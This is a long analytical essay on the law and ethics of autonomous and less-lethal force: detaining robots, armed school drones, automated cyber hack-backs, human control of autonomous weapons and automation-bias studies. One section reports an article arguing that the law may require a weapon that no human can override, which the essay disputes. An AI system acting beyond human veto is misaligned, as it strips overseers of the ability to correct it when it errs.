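A spoken warning uses no force, and police normally have to give one before they shoot. But audible warnings can do permanent harm. A siren in a packed stadium may start a crush, and some loudspeakers are powerful enough to damage hearing.

Blocking someone's way interferes with the right to freedom of movement. Brehm explains that a state may restrict this right if a law provides for it and the restriction is necessary for a purpose such as public order. Detention is more serious, because the state takes on wider duties towards anyone it detains. The European Court of Human Rights treats the difference between restricting movement and detaining someone as one of degree and intensity, and holding someone even very briefly can count as detention. A robot that stands in a doorway, so that a visitor has to leave by another door, has probably only restricted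 his movement. If a second robot stands in the other doorway and the two keep him there until guards arrive, that may be detention. Each robot has only blocked a doorway, so the system would have to keep track of whether he still has a way out.

Companies have marketed robots as able to detain people. Brehm quotes a description of the Guardium, an uncrewed patrol vehicle, as able to hold back "suspicious elements" until security forces arrive, and mentions a report that it had already detained someone who crossed a fence. But a state that detains a person as a security threat must show that the person is a threat. It also may not keep people in detention for illegal entry by applying a mandatory rule to a broad category, and a target profile closely resembles such a rule.

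Mistakes are easier to correct when an official is present. In a case from Azerbaijan, airport border control held a passenger because of a database error, and an official cleared it up in time. The European Court found no deprivation of liberty, because such a check does not count as one if it lasts only as long as the formalities strictly require. An automated system might have held him much longer if no official had been available to step in.

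A drone that follows someone mainly affects his privacy. It may record where he lives and whom he meets, which can breach data-protection rules. After an operator calls the drone back, people still know what it has shown them. A frightened teenager may also run into traffic to get away from it.

### Jamming and switching things off

Jamming drowns out a radio signal, and the signal returns when the jammer stops. A drone that loses its link may hover, land or fly home, but it may also fall on someone. Telecommunications law generally forbids private individuals to jam signals, partly because a jammer can also block emergency calls. Exceptions tend to cover only the armed forces and certain public agencies.

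Switching off electricity or a computer network carries a similar risk. An engineer can restore power to a building in ten minutes, but by then a resident on a ventilator may have died. Anyone automating a shutdown therefore first needs to find out what else depends on the same frequency, cable or server.

### Less-lethal weapons

Less-lethal weapons include batons, tear gas, water cannon and stun guns such as the Taser. The United Nations' human-rights office published the main international standard, *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020). The advance text of that guidance, *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), avoids the word "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill.

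The advance text applies the usual test of necessity to these weapons too. Police should delay a confrontation if doing so makes violence less likely and endangers nobody. They may not use force that is likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passively resisting person obey. This would rule out a machine that gave a Taser shock to everyone who failed to obey its orders, because it would shock protesters sitting on the ground and deaf people who had not heard the orders.

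Police must also take special care with people who may be hurt more than others by force, such as children, pregnant women and people who have taken drugs. UN Human Rights cites British medical advisers who warned that a Taser may be more likely to affect the heart of someone with heart disease. Neither an officer nor a machine can see heart disease, but an officer may hear a relative shout a warning, and a machine with a microphone might understand it too if its designers had prepared it to. A Taser can also lock a person's muscles, so someone on a staircase or halfway up a fence may fall head first, unable to put out his hands.

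After any death or injury, officers must report promptly to their superiors, and an independent authority must investigate. The report should explain why the officers used force and what they did to avoid it. If a machine had fired by itself, someone else would have to explain why.

Calling a weapon non-lethal does not lower the legal standard for using it. Brehm notes that when a tear-gas grenade killed a demonstrator in Turkey, the European Court described it as both "lethal force" and "potentially lethal force" in the same paragraph. She concludes that an autonomous sentry needs essentially the same human control over each use of force whether it carries bullets or a weapon marketed as non-lethal. The legal duties depend on who the person is and what the device does to him, which nobody knows in advance. Her conclusion seems right for anything that shocks, sprays or hits people, but it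 is harder to accept for a gate that leaves people free to turn back, because an ordinary fence also stops everyone without anybody deciding to stop them.

### Destroying objects and stopping vehicles

Jamming does nothing to a drone without a radio link, like those that flew at Zaporizhzhia, so soldiers may have to shoot it down. Nobody is aboard, so the direct loss is only property. In war the drone must be a military objective, and in peacetime the police need legal authority to destroy it. The Pentagon's directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if they target only equipment.

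But people may be standing under the drone when it falls, or next to the machine's target, as they were in Zaporizhzhia. People far away may also depend on the target. A pumping station can be empty and still supply a whole town, which is one reason the laws of war specially protect things that civilians need to survive. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea presents neither problem.

Stopping a vehicle with people in it is much closer to using force on them. When the US Coast Guard shoots out the engines of a smuggler's boat, it is there to pick up the crew, but a drone that did the same and flew on would leave them adrift, perhaps to die of thirst. Cutting a car's power at a traffic light merely stops it, but doing so on a motorway bend could kill everyone inside. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that police had "seized" a driver who died when he crashed into a lorry they had put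 across the road, so such a stop must be reasonable, as a shooting must be. A machine can often avoid a crash by following the car until it slows down. It can't do this with an aircraft in flight, and disabling the engines may kill everyone on board.

### Reversible measures between states

International law has a rule about reversibility for states that retaliate against each other. A state injured by another's breach of an obligation may take countermeasures, which means temporarily ceasing to honour an obligation of its own in order to make the other state comply. It might freeze the other government's assets, for example. The Articles on State Responsibility (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions.

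Under Article 49, states must "as far as possible" take countermeasures in a way that lets them resume the suspended obligation. For example, a government that freezes a bank account can later unfreeze it. According to the International Law Commission, a state that can choose between several lawful and effective measures should pick one that lets it resume the obligation, because the purpose is to persuade, and irreparable damage could amount to punishment. The duty is not absolute, since some side effects are permanent. If a state suspends a trade agreement and a company goes bankrupt as a result, resuming the agreement will not revive the company.

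Article 49 is therefore much more about whether two states can return to their normal legal relations than about whether the harm to people can be undone. Suppose an automated response to a cyberattack wipes a foreign hospital's records. The state that responded can go back to respecting the other's sovereignty the next day, but the records are gone. Other articles partly fill this gap by requiring countermeasures to be proportionate and prohibiting any that involve military force or affect fundamental human rights, so no state can use the law of countermeasures to justify shooting someone.

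Courts have said little about how reversible a measure must be. In ruling on Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube during a dispute with Hungary, the International Court of Justice accepted that countermeasures must be reversible. But it did not apply that requirement because it had already found the diversion disproportionate. Chatham House observes that neither state practice nor later case law has sufficiently worked out the conditions for countermeasures.

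### Automated responses to cyberattack

Governments want to automate cyber defence because an attack can spread faster than people can react. Much of this automation is uncontroversial because it works inside the defender's own network and an engineer can reverse a mistake. For example, a firewall can block suspicious traffic, and a program can isolate an infected computer.

The difficult case is the "hack-back", in which the defender's software breaks into the computer the attack seems to come from. Mayhem, an early prototype designed to repel intruders and exploit weaknesses in their systems, won a 2016 competition run by the Pentagon's research agency. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, asks whether a state could justify an automated hack-back as a countermeasure. The software would have to establish that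 the attack broke international law and that a particular state was responsible, then choose a proportionate response and stop once it had worked.

Stroppa thought the software of the time could do none of this reliably. AI has advanced a great deal since, and may now handle much of the technical analysis. But a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. Honest belief excused the soldiers in Gibraltar, whereas a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong country may have broken the law itself, even if it sincerely trusted its software. This mistake is likely because attackers work through other people's computers. A hack-back could disable a clinic's server in a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

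Before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must also call on the other state to stop. Under Article 52 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), urgency can excuse the injured state from announcing the countermeasure and offering to negotiate, but not from making that demand. Austria considers that cyber operations may often be urgent enough for this exception, according to CCDCOE, NATO's cyber-defence research centre. Software could send the demand automatically, but if it acted two seconds later, the other government would have no real chance to comply.

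If a hack-back is lawful at all, cutting off the attacking server for an hour fits Article 49 better than deleting its files. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state could pick either of two reversible measures, while a few wanted it to pick the one less likely to worsen the dispute.

Stroppa suggests that states could cautiously automate retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as withdrawing voluntary aid. This is a sensible limit because if the software misidentifies the country responsible, the state using it will have treated that country unfairly but won't have broken the law.

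### Axon's stun-gun drones

Axon, the American maker of the Taser, announced on 2 June 2022 that it would develop drones armed with stun guns and station them in schools and other public places. About a week earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to fire sprinklers. In his book on the idea, a drone launches automatically when a microphone detects gunfire (*Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*). But his proposed rules required a human operator to take legal and moral responsibility for any decision affecting a person (DroneDJ, 2022).

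Axon's ethics board of outside advisers had studied armed drones for more than a year. The board had never considered using them against mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A few weeks before the announcement, it voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun.

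Nine members resigned on 6 June, including Ryan Calo, the law professor who had commented on the Dallas robot bomb. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the drones had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. They also objected to the constant camera surveillance and to Axon bypassing its commitment to consult them. Smith paused the programme, though The Markup reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

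Another company, Mithril Defense, has since put a similar idea into practice. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that in autumn 2026 a high school in Deltona, Florida, became the first to install the company's drones, which carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. Pilots in Texas fly them, and the company says it will ask the local police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency.

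If the gel fails, the pilot can ram the attacker at up to 60 miles an hour. Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) puts the drone's weight at about two pounds. At that speed, the drone would carry nearly three times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90 miles an hour and could easily kill a person if it hit them in the head.

### Does cheap force get used more often?

Supporters of less-lethal machines can argue that stun guns and pepper gel kill far fewer of the people they hit than bullets do. The objection is that danger and expense discourage people from using force, and a cheap machine removes both. Mithril's chief executive told CBS News that nobody minds if a drone gets shot, because it is "a lump of plastic" (*Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*). The system costs about $20,000 a year for an 80,000-square-foot school, which he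 said was less than a security officer costs.

A low death rate per use is not enough to show that a stun device is safe, because the number of deaths also depends on whether police use it instead of guns or where they would have used no weapon. Suppose a city's police shoot ten people a year and five of them die. The police then buy a stun device that kills one in every 500 people shocked, and use it 1,000 times a year. If it replaces all ten shootings, two people die each year instead of five. If it replaces none of them, seven die. In both cases the police shock about 1,000 people, most of whom they might otherwise have talked to or left alone.

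The trial that Axon's board rejected would at least have tried to replace a gun with the drone. Within weeks the company was proposing to keep such drones permanently in schools, which supports the objection. Mithril is also developing versions for workplaces and places of worship. These plans show how quickly the proposed uses expand, but not how often anyone will use the drones. Nobody has yet used Mithril's in a real shooting. The low risk can also make operators more patient.

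Cheap machines are also used in places where attacks are very rare. Geo News cites a count of 233 firearm incidents at American schools in 2025. The country has more than 100,000 schools, so the average school would have one such incident about every 400 years. If each school had just one false alarm every ten years, there would be about 40 false alarms for every real incident. A drone that responds to a false alarm by launching itself and showing a pilot the corridor does almost no harm, but if it also sprayed whoever it found there, it would mostly spray pupils and teachers.

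## Who should authorise an irreversible action, and when?

The pilots of Mithril's school drones will not wait for police permission to use force in an emergency. Anyone who arms a machine has to decide who may give permission, what it covers, how long it lasts, and what the machine does if nobody responds to a request for it. Weapons that have "a human in the loop" can still differ on all four points.

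### What an authorisation has to settle

A soldier near the weapon usually knows the ground best, while a senior officer further away may know more about the operation and has less reason to panic. The soldiers who operate Israel's guns on the Gaza fence need a commander's permission to fire, so both contribute to the decision. But asking for permission takes time, and the commander may have little information beyond the soldier's description.

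Approval by senior officials does less to protect the person in danger when they give it months before the weapon is used. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, officials review a type of weapon before troops receive it, so they know nothing about the individuals it will strike. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, also note that the 2012 version let high-ranking officials approve departures from its requirements.

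American nuclear missile crews need two officers to act together, so that neither can launch alone. An army could likewise require two people to approve a shot and let either of them stop it. It would shoot fewer people by mistake but let more attackers through. Adding the second person would prevent few mistakes if both people were looking at the same blurred picture.

Permission can cover anything from one shot at one man to a night of attacks in a valley. The more it covers, the less the person giving it can know about anyone it affects. Even permission for a single shot means little if the approver knows nothing about the target. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that pressing "fire" because a computer suggests it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really human control. An approver therefore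 needs to see the image as well as a label such as "armed person, 94%", and to know what the software may have got wrong, such as mistaking a spade for a weapon.

Permission also goes out of date, especially when the target is a person, because a man an operator identified ten seconds ago may have put his hands up since. Designers can make permission expire after a fixed time, or as soon as the person stops, turns round or drops something. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook considers the phrase "meaningful human control" useless without further definition, and proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment.

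If the radio link fails, a weapon can hold its fire, return to base or carry on under its last instructions. Where an uncrewed craft's weapons relied on an operator to select targets, the 2012 Pentagon directive barred them from selecting new ones themselves after losing contact. Holding fire rewards an enemy who jams the link, but if the weapon keeps firing, nobody can call it off when a family walks into the area.

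The last choice is who can stop the weapon. A patrol outside the perimeter may recognise a man the operator cannot make out, so it would help if the patrol, as well as the operator, could stop it.

### Before the mission or at the moment of attack?

In May 2025 Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group in Geneva, asked governments whether people must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and engages targets. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said no (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). Germany expected people to exercise most control before that stage. France wanted them to set limits on time, space and objectives beforehand and to monitor the weapon's reliability while it operated. France also accepted that some situations would need more direct control, such as switching the weapon off where feasible.

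Turkey also denies that constant direct control is necessary. A United Nations transcript from the last day of the September 2026 talks records its understanding that a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Turkey did not say what self-protection might involve. If it includes shooting, a weapon could kill someone to protect itself hours after a commander approved the mission.

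Human Rights Watch argued the opposite at the meeting in May 2025. It said people should exercise control at the time of the attack, because the user has to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage at that moment.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts advance approval in principle, but only if every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. Few uses against people could meet that condition. The ICRC also expects commanders to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, which they can do only if they tightly restrict the targets, the area and the time.

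Suppose a ship's captain, far from any air route, sets a gun to fire, for the next ten minutes, at any object approaching at the speed of a missile. The captain can think through nearly everything that might trigger it, but no commander can do that for everyone who might walk through a valley in a week. A better sensor helps meet the ICRC's condition only if the commander can predict how the weapon will respond to what it senses.

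The Netherlands has defended a looser form of human control, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reply that this is little help with targets of opportunity, which planners didn't know about. They also think no single formula should cover all weapons and uses, because it would be too permissive for some and too restrictive for others.

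People who watch a screen for hours get bored and lose focus, so a careful decision made in advance may be better than one made by a tired operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders would set down what a weapon may do when events move too fast or too slowly for human attention. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Unlike a patient, however, a commander would be deciding about a stranger's life without that person's consent.

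### The judgement owed to each person

Lieblich and Benvenisti object to advance approval even when it produces good results. They regard modern war as a form of government. A powerful army operating in a weak or failing state decides the fate of individuals much as an official does, so they think it should follow the basic principles of administrative law, which governs officials' decisions. One of these principles forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, that is, to commit themselves in advance so that they can no longer consider the case in front of them.

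In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented to a meeting of experts in Geneva, Lieblich (2016) gives two reasons for this obligation. Considering someone's case shows respect for that person, and officials make better decisions in a complicated world if they can adjust them. He connects the obligation with the duty in Additional Protocol I to take "constant care" to spare civilians. On his reading, soldiers must keep exercising judgement until they pull the trigger. An autonomous weapon's program settles whether to attack before anyone knows who the target will be.

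Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, an English case about government grants. The ministry had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25, and the company wanted grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials may follow a general rule if they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The case therefore leaves more room for decisions made in advance than Lieblich's argument might suggest. Its reasoning would rule out a gun that nobody is watching, since a man walking towards it could not explain to anyone why he was there, but it less clearly rules out a gun with an attentive operator who can hear him and stop it.

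Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people do exercise discretion, through the programmer who writes the rules or the commander who deploys the weapon. Lieblich answers that they exercise it too early. He adds that a weapon whose actions commanders can foresee exactly is too simple to apply the laws of war, and that one they can adjust until the last minute is perhaps not autonomous at all. The first of these claims is too broad. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea is simple and predictable, yet it can comply with the law because its surroundings are simple too. The ICRC's limits are meant to keep weapons in such places.

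Another reply is that a weapon could freeze when a situation becomes too complex. Lieblich objects that recognising complexity already takes judgement. This is a good objection, because the most dangerous mistakes occur in situations the machine does not classify as complex. For example, a weapon that mistakes a spade for a rifle would classify the person holding it as an ordinary armed man, so it would not freeze.

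Bullets and shells cannot adjust if circumstances change, but Lieblich points out that circumstances seldom do change in the short time between firing and impact. Mines can lie in place long enough for circumstances to change before they explode, and in his view this is what is wrong with them.

The argument for an individual decision is weakest for enemy soldiers, whom the law generally allows attackers to kill because of their status. Lieblich replies that the moral reason for this permission is a presumption that soldiers are dangerous, so someone must be able to notice when the presumption fails, such as when a soldier collapses. That supports a duty to look for surrender and injury, but it does not show that a rifleman owes each advancing enemy an individual decision, and armies have never fought that way.

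Lieblich limits his conclusion to machines that cannot exercise "true" discretion, and in 2016 he could describe autonomous weapons as following predetermined algorithms. Current AI can respond sensibly to situations that no programmer listed, so it is no longer accurate to assume that the program settles every case in advance. Whether a state may leave its judgement about a person's life to such a system is a separate question, because the commander who activated it has still not considered that person.

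*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article on the limits of law, focuses on the freedom not to fire rather than on the judgement itself. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI warns that programming a weapon to attack every lawful target it finds could turn this permission into an order. Commanders could avoid some of this by authorising less than the law allows, but they would have to decide in advance when to show mercy as well.

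### Can human intervention make things worse?

In *Machine Learning Weapons* (2019), a law-journal article, the American law professor Peter Margulies proposes a standard he calls "dynamic diligence", which would let autonomous weapons operate independently, subject to frequent human review. The weapon would have to request human review before attacking in riskier settings, such as towns with civilians, and people could override it at any time. Elsewhere it could attack without separate approval, especially when waiting for a person would defeat the purpose. Margulies regards whether human involvement protects civilians as a question for evidence, and would not require a person to step in where a machine did the job as well or better.

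Lieblich's point about freezing applies here too, because the weapon has to detect that it is in a risky setting before it can request help. A commander can solve part of the problem by marking every town and road on the weapon's map as a place where it must request help, but the map will not show a family that has fled into the hills.

*Machine Learning Weapons* goes further than Margulies by arguing that the law may sometimes require a weapon that nobody can override. Suppose a future weapon chooses a target whose destruction will kill ten civilians. The supervisor finds the choice strange and orders a strike on another target that seems more clearly lawful, and more than ten civilians die. The article compares such a weapon to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered moves that human experts had not considered.

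The example works only because the reader knows the machine is right. The supervisor sees a strange choice that could be brilliant or a malfunction, and the article concedes that people may be unable to tell from inside such a system that something has gone wrong. A bad move in Go loses a game, but a faulty weapon without an override will go on killing until it runs out of ammunition or time.

The article supports a test proposed by another lawyer, Schuller, under which the user must be able to predict with reasonable confidence that the weapon will obey the laws of war. If the user can do so, nobody needs to approve each lethal act, and programming alone can provide enough control. This resembles the ICRC's condition, but the ICRC wants commanders to ensure that every possible strike is lawful, whereas "reasonable" confidence leaves room for strikes that go wrong, including ones that hit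 passers-by.

### What the Geneva drafts ask people to do

Most drafts in Geneva used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but governments did not fully agree on what it meant. Australia used "judgement" for commanders' decisions, such as whether to use a particular weapon in an operation, and "control" for the measures that determine the weapon's effects, including testing and limits on its use. South Africa instead used "control" for direct involvement with the weapon as it engages a target.

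"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control may vary. Ireland suggested that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a town, and that people should exercise more judgement where targets are hard to tell apart. Human Rights Watch wanted the reverse, with the control people have over a weapon determining where they may use it. It feared that weapons built for empty places would later turn up in crowded ones. The United States opposed the phrase because it is not an existing rule of law and states interpret it differently. It preferred to list concrete measures.

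Under the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, states should put the weapons under a responsible chain of command and have a person assess the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. They should also be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Read literally, "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can deactivate, provided it eventually destroys or disables itself.

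That list does not require a person to approve each strike. The draft describes a careful form of advance approval. The ICRC accepts something similar, but also demands that every possible strike be lawful. The draft was also weaker than an earlier version. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 draft prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By January 2026 the chair had moved the reference to human control from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to these weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. This made it harder to argue that the law already requires such control.

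The final text seems to have kept a shorter phrase, "control and human judgement". Neither In den Bosch nor Turkey used the words "context-appropriate" in their statements about it. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, In den Bosch said that the adopted report also specifies how people exercise such control. But the final text no longer included the rule that a person must authorise material changes to a mission, and Russia still wanted to leave the methods of control to each state. A government could therefore endorse the report and choose any of the arrangements that follow.

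### A figure at the fence

Suppose sixty soldiers are asleep at an army base near a farming village, in a quiet part of a country at war. A machine gun with a heat camera covers the fence. At two in the morning the camera detects someone 300 metres away, walking towards the base with a long object in his hand. He is a farmer with a spade, looking for a broken water pipe. At walking pace he will reach the fence in about three and a half minutes.

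When approval is required at the moment of firing, the gun alerts an operator and cannot fire until she agrees. She sees a pale shape and the label "armed person". She may wrongly approve the shot because she trusts the label or is frightened, so the safeguard depends heavily on how often operators make such mistakes. The farmer can also die after a reasonable decision. Suppose she approves the shot when he ignores a first warning, but he then hears the second, drops the spade and raises his hands. If her approval lasts thirty seconds, the gun may still shoot him. Her approval should expire as soon as his behaviour changes.

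If the operator does not answer, the gun does not fire and the farmer reaches the fence alive. This default puts the army at risk when the person approaching is an attacker. The army needs a second operator or a sentry behind the gun, because an enemy who jams the link stops the gun from firing.

With supervision and a veto, the gun will fire when the figure is 100 metres away unless the operator stops it. She has more than two minutes to do so if she notices him at once. If he climbs out of a ditch 120 metres away, she has about 14 seconds. The gun will fire even if she hasn't responded because she is watching another camera or her screen has frozen.

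The army can make this safer by having the gun hold fire whenever the link fails or the operator stops confirming that she is at her desk. The farmer is still at risk if she is at her desk but looking the wrong way. To protect him then too, the gun would have to hold fire unless she actively agreed to the shot, which is the same as requiring her approval at the moment of firing.

With advance approval, the commander switches the gun on at dusk and authorises it to shoot any armed person who comes within 100 metres before dawn. No one has to approve each shot. The gun will kill the farmer if its software mistakes his spade for a rifle. If the target profile covered every human figure, the gun would kill him even without a malfunction. The commander should have foreseen that villagers might come near the fence, so this approval fails the ICRC's condition and the gun should have stayed off.

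| Arrangement | How the farmer could be shot | What the gun does if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at the moment | The operator misjudges him, or her approval outlasts the danger she saw | Holds |
| Supervision with a veto | The operator notices too late or not at all | Fires, unless designers make it hold when she is absent or the link is down |
| Advance approval | He matches the profile that the commander authorised at dusk | Fires, since it asks nobody |

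Moving the base away from the village would protect the farmer, but not an enemy deserter who comes to the fence at night, with his rifle on his back, to surrender. The commander could protect both men better by letting the gun fire only at someone who has already fired at the base, but this would expose the sleeping soldiers to a first shot.

The gun's default determines who bears the risk when communication breaks down. If the gun holds fire, the risk falls on the soldiers inside, who have walls, sentries and some warning. If it fires, the risk falls on whoever is outside, who may not know that the gun exists. The law also favours holding fire when the person's status is unclear. Under police rules, approaching a fence is not a threat to life, and in war a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. An unanswered alarm provides no new information about the person, so it does not reduce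 the doubt.

Holding fire can also have irreversible results if the figure is carrying a bomb. But the operator may return to her desk while he is still 50 metres from the fence, and she can then decide to fire. While waiting for her, the gun can switch on a floodlight and broadcast a message in his own language, because acting by default when the operator does not answer is much easier to justify for a light and a message than for a shot.

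## Does human approval prevent wrongful attacks?

Human approval at the moment of firing protects a farmer whose spade the machine has mistaken for a rifle only if the operator notices the mistake. Psychologists have studied two ways people misjudge advice from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Either can lead to a wrongful death, because an operator may approve a wrong target or ignore a correct warning that the target is a civilian.

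### Changing one's mind on a robot's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to act as drone operators and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

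In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Participants gave up an initial judgement of "civilian" less readily than one of "enemy", but still did so often.

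Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants who changed their answers had been only about 50% confident in them, and anyone relying on a faint memory should listen to a competent partner. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent. It had told them it could be wrong, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification and that future tests should include people with relevant expertise. A real operator can usually look at the image again, although this may not help much if it is a blurred heat image.

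*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that might be wrong, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures count every change of answer, including from wrong to right, so they measure how far people followed the advice rather than how often it misled them.

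### Tests with soldiers and cadets

More recent studies have tested military personnel. For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the other group. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the other group.

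Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets did five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which comes to about 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

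Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could work. The study cannot show that training made the difference, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They also knew more about AI than the public and did better in the practice rounds, answering 77% correctly against the public's 52%. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but the public had also taken the test three years before the cadets.

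*Black Box Warfare* (Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, 2026) used a more realistic setting, a replica of a real targeting system, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. He reports no sign of automation bias but warns that this is a single study.

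The result is strong evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve a computer's suggestions. It is weaker evidence that they would catch the computer's mistakes, because a person who distrusts all recommendations equally will reject good ones along with bad ones.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether the labels that software puts on video affect decisions to fire. In Australia in 2024, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues. In one series of clips, a stranger produced either a rifle or a camera, and in another, either a gun or a phone. The label was right, wrong or missing. This made no significant difference to whether participants fired correctly, even for the last 27, who saw blurred clips.

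The trainees made serious mistakes of their own, however. Many shot the man holding the camera, which had an unusual shape. When a man in military clothing was wrongly labelled, the researchers' model gave a 94% chance of a correct decision if he held a rifle but only 32% if he held the camera. In the blurred clips, the figures were 87% and 20%. Correct labels did not significantly help, and most participants who decided wrongly felt sure they were right.

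About half the labels in the Australian test were wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake. An army would probably buy a more accurate system, whose operators would see a long run of correct answers before the first error. Dratsch and colleagues created that situation in an experiment described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays with suggestions the radiologists thought came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

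Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that similarly found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reducing a weapon's error rate may therefore make its operator worse at catching the remaining errors.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units normally relied on the automatic settings.

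In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as a missile flying at the battery, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly planes. The crew had about a minute to decide. A British military inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and that the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

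Crews can also reject correct information from a system. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers who had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, Lavender scored each Gazan from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They put the system's error rate at about 10%.

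If that is accurate, the check could catch an error only when the machine had marked a woman. Hamas's fighters are men, so a woman's name or voice revealed a mistake, but an officer who confirmed that a teacher was male still did not know whether the teacher was a fighter. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 men in about 206 hours. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of them were not militants.

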